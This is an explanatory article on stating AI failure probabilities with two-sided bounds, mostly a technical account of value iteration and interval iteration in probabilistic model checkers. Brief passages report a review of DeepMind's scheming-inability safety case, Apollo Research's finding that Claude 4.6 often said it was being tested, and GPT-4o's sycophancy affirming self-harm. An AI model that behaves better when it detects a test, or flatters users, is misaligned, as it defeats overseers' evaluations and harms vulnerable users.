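# Two-Sided Bounds and Point Estimates in AI Safety Cases

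## What a claimed failure probability says, and the ways to put a range around it

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often need to know how likely a system is to fail. The answer may be a word such as "low", a single number (a point estimate), or a lower and an upper number with the true value somewhere between them (two-sided bounds). For example, "This system fails in 1 of 1,000 uses" gives a point estimate of 0.001, but it leaves out most of what a reader would need to rely on it.

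The meaning of a claimed failure probability depends on what counts as a use. If a use is one chatbot reply, and each reply fails independently with probability 0.001, then a conversation of 50 replies contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. If a use is the whole conversation, the figure is 0.1%. The mix of uses matters too, since a failure rate measured on office questions is little evidence of the rate among users who are trying to extract something dangerous. "Fails" also needs a definition, because a wrong date and a working recipe for a nerve agent could both count. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard for checking products against limits, calls for an unambiguous description of both the thing under test and the property measured. In one of its examples, a shipment of apples, the infected share by mass usually differs from the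 infected share by number.

The claim also doesn't show how anyone arrived at the number or how far off it could be. A failure probability of 0.001 could come from one failure in 1,000 tests, 100 failures in 100,000 tests, a calculation on a mathematical model, or an engineer's hunch.

Published safety arguments for AI have gaps of this kind. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no definition of "severe harm", so the outside reviewers had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails.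 "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not claim a probability, but anyone who wanted to attach one to its claim would first have to settle these questions.

### Where failure probabilities appear

DeepMind's argument is a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and AI developers have since written them into their safety policies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the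 claim.

A probability in a safety case can be part of a claim or a measure of confidence in that claim, and the two are easy to confuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the probability inside a claim ("the probability of harm above a given size is no more than Z%") from confidence that the claim is true. In the paper's analogy, a weather forecaster predicts sun, and confidence in the prediction comes from a record of such forecasts being right 19 times out of 20. A developer can gain confidence by making a weaker claim, since it is easier to be confident that the risk stays below Z% than that there is no risk.

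Confidence in an argument also falls as more parts have to hold. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber misuse case with only seven parts, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952). They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence in parts that rest on judgements about the future.

Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. The failure probability is usually the share of tests that went wrong, which measures performance on those tests and may not match performance more widely. In 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published guidance that separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from wider performance, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* lists conflating different measures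 of performance among the faults the guidance addresses. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, recommends that evaluators record the system version, the test environment, the task, the criteria for success and how hard they tried to draw the behaviour out. It also recommends that they state the assumptions connecting the observed behaviour to a risk in the world.

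A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and a model card is an earlier, shorter form. Either may imply a failure probability without giving a number. According to DeepMind's outside reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes a rule that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the developer assumes that models built before the next regular round of tests also lack that capability. That assumption has some probability of being wrong, which readers have to guess.

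### Five ways to state the number

A point estimate doesn't show how large its error might be. An estimate of 0.001 could be right to the fourth decimal place or wrong by a factor of ten. A point estimate may still be the best single guess available, and it may be enough for ranking ten models by reliability.

A sound bound, at the other extreme, is proved never to be on the wrong side of the true value, given the stated model. The term comes from probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates the chance that a mathematical model of a system ever enters a bad state. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) derives lower and upper values that enclose the true probability after any number of calculation steps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) calls this sort of procedure an "anytime algorithm", because an analyst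 can stop it at any moment and the true value will lie between the two current bounds. A sound bound can start as a guess. The method in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) guesses an upper bound and reports it only after proving it correct. These proofs apply only to the model, so if the modellers left out a way for the real system to fail, the system's true failure probability may lie outside the bounds.

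Most ranges in evaluation reports are confidence intervals, which support a much weaker claim. A confidence interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in at least a stated share of repeated uses, such as 95%. In ISO's version, θ is the unknown quantity and T₁ and T₂ are calculated from the data; the probability that T₁ ≤ θ ≤ T₂ must be at least 1 − α, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The true value θ stays fixed while the two ends vary from sample to sample, so the 95% describes the procedure rather than the particular interval it produced. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* gives the example of an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 and calls its meaning "impossible to describe" once actual numbers have replaced the formula. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* states that a particular interval either contains the true value or does not.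 Even for the procedure, the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, for instance that the testers drew their tests at random from the uses that matter.

A 95% confidence interval is not a sound bound. Even if every assumption holds, a developer who publishes twenty such intervals should expect one on average to miss the true value, and readers can't tell which one from the published numbers. Twenty pairs of sound bounds, each for its own model, would all contain the true value. Moving to 99.9% makes misses rarer but doesn't prove that the failure rate lies inside the interval, and it could still be just above. Trained readers also misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers,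 clinicians and statistics teachers, and found that people often read a confidence interval as a probability range for the true value.

Those readers are thinking of a credible interval: a range that holds a stated share of someone's probability after the evidence is taken into account. If an assessor's 95% credible interval for the failure rate runs from 0.0004 to 0.003, the assessor does give 95% probability to that range. A credible interval requires a prior distribution, which states how likely the assessor thought each possible failure rate was before seeing any tests. Two assessors with the same results and different priors can arrive at different intervals without either making an arithmetic mistake. When failures are rare and tests few, the interval may depend heavily on the prior.

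Last, an expert or a panel may state a range by judgement. Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which panel members make separate estimates and then revise them after seeing each other's, with language models in place of the experts. This made the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate. A range given by judgement is only a report of what someone believes. Outsiders can check such ranges when the same people have given many of them on questions whose answers later became known. A record of this kind justified the weather forecaster's 95%, but nobody has one for AI catastrophes.

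### Why a range is wide

Suppose a program runs in rounds. In each round it fails with probability 0.0004, finishes safely with probability 0.4996, and otherwise goes on to another round. An analyst calculates ten rounds ahead and finds that the program has failed by then with probability about 0.00080 and is still running with probability about 0.00098. The total failure probability is therefore between about 0.00080, if none of the remaining runs ever fail, and 0.00178, if they all do. Quatmann and Katoen build their bounds on the same split between what has happened within a given number of steps and what could still happen afterwards. Calculating five more rounds narrows the range to about 0.00080 to 0.00083. This requires no new information about the program, because the width of the range came from unfinished computation.

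When an interval is wide because there are too few samples, only new results can narrow it. Further analysis of the same 1,000 results won't narrow a properly calculated interval, because the uncertainty comes from which tests happened to fail. Each test of a language model is itself a run on a computer, so more computing can narrow the interval indirectly by allowing more tests.

The remaining cause is missing knowledge, which more computing of the same sort does not reduce. Singapore AISI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw Claude 4.6 often state that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running ten times as many recognisable tests will narrow the interval around its behaviour under test, but will not change the gap between that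 behaviour and its behaviour in use. Evaluators have to change their methods, for example by removing the cues that let the model recognise a test.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, separates chance variation ("aleatory" uncertainty) from missing knowledge ("epistemic" uncertainty). Chance variation makes small samples unreliable. Published ranges seldom cover every source of uncertainty. The width of an ordinary confidence interval reflects only sampling, so the interval can be very narrow even when very little is known about whether the tests resemble real use.

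### Acceptable, unacceptable or undecided

A range becomes useful once there is a limit to compare it with. Let t be the highest failure probability that a regulator will tolerate, l the lower bound and u the upper bound. The system is acceptable if u is at most t, and unacceptable if l exceeds t. In every other case the evidence leaves the matter undecided. With t = 0.001:

| Range for the failure probability | Comparison with the limit | Verdict |
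|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 to 0.0008 | The upper bound is below 0.001 | Acceptable |
| 0.0015 to 0.0040 | The lower bound is above 0.001 | Unacceptable |
| 0.0004 to 0.0030 | The limit falls inside the range | Undecided |

A point estimate p amounts to a range with both ends at p. It always passes or fails the system, because "undecided" would require both p ≤ t and t < p. On the evidence in the table's last row, an analyst who reports 0.0009 passes the system, and one who reports the midpoint, 0.0017, fails it. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal measurement, warns that when a measured value lies very close to the limit, a decision based on that value alone can have a 50% chance of being wrong. When a range crosses the limit, the guide says that conformity "cannot be decided", and ISO likewise lists an inconclusive result beside conformity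 and non-conformity.

ISO gives no rule for what to do next, and the sensible step depends on why the range is wide. The program that runs in rounds gave a range of 0.00080 to 0.00178 after ten rounds, which left the verdict undecided, and the verdict was acceptable after fifteen. If the range is wide because there are too few samples, the sensible step is to run more tests. If it is wide because knowledge is missing, the regulator may have to decide while the verdict is still "undecided", and should at least know that.

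A verdict of "acceptable" is also only as strong as the range behind it. If the range comes from sound bounds, the verdict is proved for a model. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the verdict comes from a procedure that is sometimes wrong, and if it is a panel's range, the verdict comes from comparing the panel's opinion with a limit.

The upper bound supports a claim of safety, and the lower bound refutes one. Measurement practice has long treated these as different burdens of proof. Under what OIML calls guarded acceptance, an inspector passes an item only if its measured value is below the limit by a safety margin. Under guarded rejection, which is for cases where a penalty needs clear evidence, the inspector fails an item only if its measured value is above the limit by a margin. OIML's example is a police radar with an uncertainty of 2% and a speed limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure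 that a driver broke the limit, the police should issue a ticket only if the reading is at least about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 103 km/h gets no ticket, but that reading doesn't show that the driver kept to the limit.

Much of the evidence about AI systems can only refute a claim that risk is low, because it gives only a lower bound on the risk. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that this is true of standard value iteration, the algorithm that most model checkers used for years and that sometimes reported badly wrong probabilities. Searches for bad behaviour also give lower bounds, but on how severe a failure can be rather than how frequent. Singapore AISI notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically just a lower bound on the worst the model could do. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to identify excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which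 then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. An upper bound on worst-case harm would need a different kind of evidence, and Singapore AISI judges that established evaluation methods cannot yet estimate it with high confidence.

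## Value iteration: how a model checker reported the wrong probability

A probabilistic model checker works from a complete description of a system, including every probability. It draws no samples, so its answer can be uncertain only because the calculation is unfinished. For years, the leading tools printed a single number with no indication of how far the calculation still had to go, even though a failure probability should be easier to report correctly here than anywhere else. On one model with 21 states, that number was too low by a factor of about 500.

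### Markov decision processes and the update rule

Suppose a controller has lost contact with a sensor. It can retry or switch to a backup, and each option leads with known probabilities to a recovered system, a crashed system or the same choice again. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such systems. It has a finite set of states, a set of available actions for each state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where only chance determines what happens next.

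The reachability probability is the chance that the system ever enters a given set of states, here the failure states. It depends on the policy, so analysts calculate the largest and smallest values over all policies. Safety work needs the largest value. Hartmanns and Kaminski say that verification normally assumes an adversary makes the choices.

Value iteration approaches this number step by step. Give the failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and call these starting values x₀. Then update every state from its possible successors:

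xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · xₖ(s′)

The failure state keeps the value 1. For each action, the sum averages the current values of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum corresponds to the most dangerous action. Using a minimum instead gives the smallest failure probability. After k updates, xₖ(s) is exactly the largest probability of failing within k steps from s. As k grows, the values increase towards the true reachability probability.

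The same problem can in principle be solved exactly by writing it as a linear program, which computers solve in polynomial time. But Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, say that such methods seem unable to handle large systems. Value iteration needs little more than one stored number per state and some multiplication, and it is still the main method in practice. Most entrants in tool competitions rely on some variant of it, according to Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*.

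The values usually keep getting closer to the true ones without reaching them, so the program needs a stopping rule. PRISM, one of the most widely used model checkers, offered two. Under the absolute rule, it stopped once no state's value had changed by more than a threshold ε in the latest update. The relative rule divided each change by the new value before comparing it with ε. The usual default for ε is one in a million. Neither rule guarantees that the answer is right to about six decimal places, although most users would take the default to mean that.

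### Twenty-one states and a true answer of one half

Haddad and Monmege built a Markov chain that shows the problem. Its states are numbered from 0 to 2n, and the system starts in the middle, at state n. State 0 is failure and state 2n is safety, and the system never leaves either. From the middle, the system moves one step left or one step right, each with probability 0.5. From any other inner state, it moves one step away from the middle with probability 0.5, and otherwise it returns to the middle. The two halves are mirror images and the system must eventually reach one end, so the failure probability is exactly 0.5.

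With n = 10, there are 21 states, and the threshold here is 0.001. The first update raises the value of state 1 to 1/2, because state 1 leads straight to failure half the time. The second raises state 2 to 1/4, the third raises state 3 to 1/8, and so on inwards. The tenth update raises the middle state from 0 to 1/1,024, or about 0.000977. No other value changes in that update, so the largest change is below 0.001 and the absolute rule stops the calculation. When Haddad and Monmege ran this in PRISM, it gave a failure probability of 0.000977 after 10 steps.

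With the relative rule, PRISM ran for 780 steps and returned 0.198. Both times it reported that the iteration had converged and gave no warning.

In both cases the calculation stopped because the latest change was small, but a slow calculation can still be far from the true value. In this chain the system fails only after ten steps in a row in the same direction, so nearly every attempt ends back in the middle. Once the calculation has settled down, each step closes only about 0.066% of the distance between the current value and the true one, so the remaining error is roughly 1,500 times the latest change. At step 780 the middle state's value is rising by about 0.0002 per step, or 0.1% of its current value, which satisfies the relative rule even though the value is still 0.302 too low.

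By contrast, the old stopping rule works perfectly for the previous section's program, which had a 50% chance of ending in each round, because the remaining error always equals the latest change. The rule's reliability depends on how quickly the model's runs reach a final outcome, which can't be determined from the latest change alone.

A stricter threshold reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With an absolute threshold of one in a million, the calculation on the 21-state chain would stop with an error of about 0.0015. That might be good enough in practice, but it is 1,500 times the threshold the user set.

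Value iteration starts from 0 and climbs, so, rounding aside, any error is an underestimate. PRISM's first answer, 0.000977, is just under the 0.001 limit that the previous section used for a tolerable failure probability, so an analyst who trusted it would have passed a system that fails half the time. If the analyst had asked for the probability of reaching safety instead, the same procedure would have returned 0.000977, and the system would have looked almost certain to fail.

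### Interval iteration

That second question suggests the repair, which uses the same split as the program that ran in rounds. The runs that have failed so far give a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding the undecided runs, which have reached neither end, gives an upper bound. Haddad and Monmege compute both at once, in a procedure they call interval iteration:

1. Simplify the model by graph analysis. States from which failure is impossible become a single safe state, and certain groups of states in which the system could linger for ever also have to be merged (more on these below).
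2. Set up two lists of values. In the lower list, failure has the value 1 and every other state 0. In the upper list, the safe state has the value 0 and every other state 1.
3. Update both lists with the value iteration formula.
4. Find the state with the largest gap between its upper and lower values. If that gap is at most ε, stop and return both lists. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The true probabilities always lie between the two lists. Raising a value on the right-hand side of the update formula can never lower the result, since the formula only averages and takes maxima. The update also leaves the true probabilities unchanged, because the danger of a state is the average danger of the states its worst action leads to. So if the lower list is nowhere above the true probabilities and the upper list nowhere below them, an update preserves this order. The order holds at the start because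 every probability lies between 0 and 1, so it holds at every step. The gap between the lists closes because it can't exceed the largest probability of still being undecided, which shrinks to zero under every policy once the model has been simplified.

On the 21-state chain the prototype took 10,548 steps and returned 0.4995 to 0.5005. The mirror symmetry of the chain also gives the upper bounds that PRISM's users would have seen at its two earlier stopping points:

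| Stopping rule | Steps | Number reported | Range from both bounds at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change below 0.001 | 10 | 0.000977 | 0.000977 to 0.999 |
| Relative change below 0.001 | 780 | 0.198 | 0.198 to 0.802 |
| Gap between bounds below 0.001 | 10,548 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 |

After 10 steps, the calculation had established almost nothing about the probability. PRISM's number was a correct lower bound, but PRISM wrongly reported it as the probability itself.

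Checking the failure probability against a limit may not take all 10,548 steps. If the highest tolerable probability is 0.1, the lower bound exceeds it after about 350 steps, which proves the system unacceptable. If the limit is 0.6, the upper bound drops below it after about 2,460 steps, which proves the system acceptable. The closer the limit is to the true value, the more steps the check takes, and with a limit of exactly 0.5 this calculation would never settle whether the system is acceptable.

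Stopping once the gap is small enough at the starting state, instead of waiting for it to close at every state, also saves time. Haddad and Monmege give a second chain where, with n = 10 and a threshold of 1/512, the starting state meets the threshold after 9 steps, while a state the system rarely enters needs about 60.

### How many steps it takes

Haddad and Monmege also proved a limit on the running time that can be worked out in advance. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model. Let I be a number of steps within which the system has some chance of finishing, in failure or safety, from any state and whatever actions it takes. That chance is at least ηᴵ, the probability of I of the least likely moves in a row. The probability of still being undecided after m blocks of I steps is therefore at most (1 − ηᴵ)ᵐ, and interval iteration stops after at most

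I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − ηᴵ)⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the 21-state chain η is 1/2 and I is 10, because the middle state is ten moves from either end. With ε = 0.001 the fraction comes to 7,070.1, which rounds up to 7,071, so the limit is 70,710 steps.

The prototype needed 10,548, fewer by a factor of 6.7. The structure of the chain explains nearly all of the difference. The formula allows one attempt at finishing every ten steps, but the system restarts from the middle about every three. The formula also counts only one way of finishing with probability 1/1,024, but there are two from the middle. Together, these differences give a factor of about 10/3 × 2, or 6.7.

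The limit also applies to plain value iteration. An analyst could run the lower list alone for 70,710 steps and know that the answer was within 0.001 of the truth. This is sound, but it always requires the worst-case number of steps. If the analyst also computes the upper list, they can stop once the two lists are close enough, which in this chain happens after 15% of that number.

Both approaches need more steps as the chain gets longer. The system has a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of finishing on each attempt, and an attempt takes about three steps, so getting the gap below 0.001 takes about 10.4 × 2ⁿ steps. Increasing n by one adds two states and doubles the number of steps.

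| n | States | Steps to a gap of 0.001 | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 10,548 | 70,710 |
| 20 | 41 | about 10.9 million | about 145 million |
| 30 | 61 | about 11.1 billion | about 223 billion |

An ordinary equation solver can easily solve sixty-one linear equations, so this is a weakness of iteration. The weakness matters for models with millions of states, where solving the equations directly may be infeasible. Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025), in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, say that all earlier practical variants of value iteration need exponentially many updates on Markov chains in the worst case. On Markov chains, their method preprocesses the chain in almost linear time, then guesses some of the values, and needs only subexponentially many updates.

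In principle, the interval can give the exact answer. If every probability in the model is a fraction, the answer is also a fraction, and its denominator can't exceed a known size. Once the interval is narrow enough, it contains only one such fraction. Haddad and Monmege's upper bound on the number of steps this takes is about 155 billion for the 21-state chain, so the result is mostly of theoretical interest.

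### End components

Interval iteration must first merge groups of states called end components. An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions. These actions never lead outside the set, so the system can stay in it forever, and they make every state in the set reachable from every other.

One of Haddad and Monmege's examples contains two states, s and s′, that lead to each other. From s′, a policy can also exit the loop, which leads to failure or safety with probability 0.5 each. Cycling between s and s′ never causes a failure, so the largest failure probability from either state is 0.5, which a policy reaches by exiting at some point.

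In the upper list, both states start at 1. State s leads only to s′, so its new value is 1. State s′ takes the larger of 0.5, from leaving, and 1, from going back to s, so its new value is also 1. Every later update gives the same values because each state's bound depends on the other's. A third state in the example fails directly with probability 0.2 and moves to s with probability 0.5. Its true failure probability is 0.45, but its upper bound stays at 0.7.

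These upper bounds are correct, since 1 is above 0.5 and 0.7 is above 0.45, but they are useless. Because the gap never closes, the program never stops. The lower list doesn't have this problem, because it climbs from 0 and meets the true value first. This may be partly why tool builders could ignore end components for so long. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), which extends the methods to models with two opposing players, notes that the upper list can settle on a wrong value exactly when end components are present.

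The fix is to collapse each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can lead out of it. In the example, s and s′ become one state whose only action is the way out, and its upper bound falls to 0.5 in one update. Merging the two states does not change the largest failure probability, because a policy inside the component can always reach any of its exits. For the smallest failure probability, the component is merged with the safe state, because a policy can stay in the component forever and never fail.

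A program can find all the maximal end components in polynomial time, but collapsing them changes the model's structure and needs extra memory, which model checkers often run out of first. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* describes algorithms that spread this work out. They explore the model by simulation and periodically collapse only the end components among the states visited so far.

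### Errors in standard benchmarks

Haddad and Monmege designed their chain to make value iteration fail, and their paper reports no experiments on realistic models. In 2017, Baier, Klein and colleagues reported such experiments in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*. They first tried a simple example of Haddad and Monmege's on three model checkers, PRISM, MRMC and IscasMC, and all three failed. On a 41-state model with a true answer of 0.5, MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943. Haddad and Monmege's chain has 41 states when n = 20, and a relative threshold of one in a million would stop value iteration on that chain at the value PRISM returned.

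They then put interval iteration into PRISM and ran 294 combinations of model and question from PRISM's own benchmark suite, with a threshold of one in a million. Where they could get exact answers for comparison, interval iteration had the precision it promised. Under the absolute rule, plain value iteration missed the requested precision in 67 of the 294 cases:

| Error larger than | All 294 cases | The 184 cases about probabilities |
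|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 67 | 34 |
| 0.00001 | 44 | not totalled separately here |
| 0.0001 | 17 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the cases about probabilities were off by more than 0.00001. The two largest errors came from questions about expected values. In one, the correct expected number of steps was 3,267, but the absolute rule gave 3,266.9987 and the relative rule gave 3,262.69.

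The alarming result came from separate work on a simplified model of an error handler, which nobody had designed to make value iteration fail. With the same threshold of one in a million, value iteration returned 0.328597 and interval iteration returned 0.687089. The difference is about 360,000 times the threshold and would change most decisions based on the probability.

Interval iteration keeps two lists, so each step takes more computation, and it may also need more steps. Baier and colleagues measured the extra work on questions about expected values, which are harder because they have no ready-made upper bound, like 1 for probabilities, so the program has to calculate one first. They called the increase in steps benign, although one case went from 5 steps to 159. The largest relative increases in running time came where value iteration had taken less than a second, and elsewhere they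 were modest. The extra work was smaller still for probabilities. Baier and colleagues also split models into parts that feed into one another and solved them in order, starting from the end, which often cut the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more.

### Cheaper ways to the same guarantee

Interval iteration allows for any outcome of the undecided runs. Sound value iteration, from Quatmann and Katoen, uses the decided runs to narrow the range of outcomes it allows for the undecided ones.

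For each state s of a Markov chain, sound value iteration tracks xₖ(s), the probability that a run from s fails within k steps, and yₖ(s), the probability that it is still undecided after k steps. The ratio xₖ(s) / (1 − yₖ(s)) is the share of decided runs that failed. Quatmann and Katoen proved that the largest such ratio among the undecided states is an upper bound on the failure probability from any of them, and the smallest is a lower bound. The upper bound holds because of the following argument, in which s is the undecided state with the highest true failure probability, p. Any run from s that eventually fails either does so within k steps or is still undecided after k steps, in a state whose failure probability is at most p. So p ≤ xₖ(s) + yₖ(s)·p, which rearranges to p ≤ xₖ(s) / (1 − yₖ(s)).

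Sound value iteration can take far fewer steps than interval iteration. In a small example whose true answer is 0.75, PRISM and another model checker, Storm, both returned 0.7248 by plain value iteration with a threshold of one in a million. Interval iteration reached the correct answer after roughly 300,000 steps. On the Markov chain version of the example, sound value iteration found the exact answer after three steps. By then, 99.996% of runs from the starting state were still undecided. Three quarters of the 0.004% that had finished had reached the target, and the ratio was the same for every other undecided state.

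The trick helps little on Haddad and Monmege's chain. The true failure probability is 0.75 in the state next to failure and 0.25 in the state next to safety, so the ratios always differ by at least 0.5. This halves the gap at best, and the method would still need about 9,500 steps instead of 10,548. Across 130 benchmark cases, Quatmann and Katoen found an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration.

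MDPs need more care, because the action that seems to give the largest probability after a few steps may not do so in the long run. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the largest probability is 0.5, but the ratios for the actions that looked best after two steps would have given an "upper bound" of 0.29. Their algorithm therefore also calculates how low the bound can go before a different action would look best, and keeps the bound from going any lower. In the example, this keeps it at 0.75.

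Optimistic value iteration, the guess-and-prove method of Hartmanns and Kaminski, works as follows:

1. Run plain value iteration until the old stopping rule is satisfied.
2. Guess an upper bound for every state by adding a small margin to its value.
3. Update the guessed values once. If none of them rises, they are true upper bounds.
4. If the guess fails, or the range is still too wide, keep iterating, with a stricter threshold where necessary, and try again.

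The test in step 3 works because the lower list starts below the guess and an update preserves that order. If the update doesn't raise the guess, the lower list always stays at or below it. The lower list converges to the true values, so they can't be above the guess either. This argument doesn't require collapsing end components first.

Hartmanns and Kaminski give an example of a small model whose true answer is 0.5, with a threshold of 0.05. Plain value iteration stops at 0.42, which is off by more than the threshold. Their algorithm first guesses an upper bound of 0.47, but an update raises the guess to 0.476, so the algorithm rejects it and continues. Later, the lower bound is 0.474 and the guess is 0.524. The next update raises the lower bound to 0.479 and lowers the guess to 0.519, so the algorithm can stop with a range that contains 0.5.

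In most of Hartmanns and Kaminski's tests, the proof added less than 50% to the running time of plain value iteration. When all the methods started from the same simplified models, their method was also faster than interval iteration and sound value iteration on all but six of the questions about probabilities. It may never finish if its guesses keep failing, but they never saw this happen on a benchmark model.

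### The defence of the old rule

Hartmanns and Kaminski also give the best defence of the old stopping rule, which is that value iteration has converged fast enough on most case studies so far to give the precision the user asked for. In the 2017 benchmarks, it met the requested precision in 227 of 294 cases, and it was always accurate enough for anyone who needed a probability only to within 0.01. The old rule is probably fine for comparing five designs and picking one to develop further.

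The benchmark record is weaker as a defence of a safety claim, because it covers models that other people have already built, and an analyst with a new model needs to know whether the answer for that model is right. Plain value iteration reports convergence whether its answer is right or off by 0.36, so the analyst can't tell from its output. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's own tests, on 94 cases from a different benchmark set, plain value iteration again gave some wrong answers, while all the methods with two-sided bounds were correct wherever a reference answer existed.

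The models on which the old rule fails may also be the ones that matter most for safety. It fails when a system recovers from nearly every disturbance, starts again, and reaches a final outcome only after a run of unlikely events, which is how engineers design fault-tolerant systems to behave. The error handler that gave 0.33 instead of 0.69 was inspired by work on hardware-assisted fault tolerance. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* illustrates a hard case for simulation with a similar system, a communication protocol that fails only after three failed messages in a row. Two or three examples don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a good average over benchmarks shouldn't reassure someone assessing a system with many layers of recovery.

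The same stopping rule has also given wrong results outside reachability. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (Meggendorfer, 2023) examined how PRISM calculates the long-run share of time a system spends in each state. PRISM again stopped when the values changed little, and on a model with only four states the result could be arbitrarily wrong. This was harder to fix because there was no known general way to check whether the current values were close to the correct ones. Meggendorfer avoided this problem by treating the share of time in a state as an average reward, for which lower and upper bounds were available.

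The remaining argument for plain value iteration is that it takes less computation, and optimistic value iteration has removed most of that advantage. Its guarantee covers only the model as written, not rounding errors or software faults, but it usually takes less than 50% more computation than the unguaranteed method. In 2019 several model checkers still used plain value iteration by default because the alternatives took effort to implement. Hartmanns and Kaminski wrote that there was "no more excuse" for doing so.

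## What a guaranteed interval still assumes: rounding, software and the model

For the 21-state chain, interval iteration returned a range of 0.4995 to 0.5005, and Haddad and Monmege proved that such a range must contain the true answer. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic on a given model. But computers round most of the numbers they store, the program may contain mistakes, and the model's probabilities may differ from those of the system it describes. Any of these can put the system's true failure probability outside the computed range. Rounding and software errors now have good remedies. Errors in the model can be far larger, and more computation does not reduce them.

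### Rounding

Model checkers usually store each probability as a 64-bit floating-point number. This format can hold 1/2 or 7/8 exactly but not 1/10 or 1/3, so the processor rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store.

Rounding can break a proved bound. Suppose a machine that keeps only three decimals analyses a system that fails if two steps in a row go wrong, each with probability 1/3. The true failure probability is 1/9, or 0.1111… In both the lower list and the upper list, the machine stores 1/3 as 0.333, multiplies 0.333 by itself and rounds the result, 0.110889, to 0.111. The reported range is therefore 0.111 to 0.111, and the true value lies just above it.

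Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found the same fault in working tools. His test model had a true probability of 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸. The next number above 0.5 that the 64-bit format can hold is about 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁶, so the true probability is rounded to 0.5. He used several model checkers to test whether the probability was at most 0.5, and the correct result was no. Storm returned yes, even when he requested a sound algorithm. The model checker mcsta also returned yes, and its interval iteration gave a range of 0.5 to 0.5. PRISM's interval iteration gave the correct result with a threshold of 10⁻¹¹ but the wrong one with a stricter threshold of 10⁻¹².

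An error of 10⁻¹⁸ is harmless on its own, but it can cause a large error when the answer to one question depends on the answer to another. Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues had shown this in 2008 in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Reliability of Results*, using a very similar model. They asked for the probability of reaching a state from which the chance of a certain event was at most 0.5, while passing only through states with a particular label. No state had that label, so only the starting state could count. The chance of the event from there was 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, just over the limit, so the correct answer was 0. PRISM and MRMC both rounded that chance to 0.5, counted the starting state and returned 1.

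Small errors can also build up over a long calculation. Hartmanns gives the example of an American Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile in February 1991, and 28 people died. Its software calculated the time by multiplying a clock reading by a rounded version of 1/10. After 100 hours of operation, the accumulated error put the Scud's calculated position off by more than half a kilometre.

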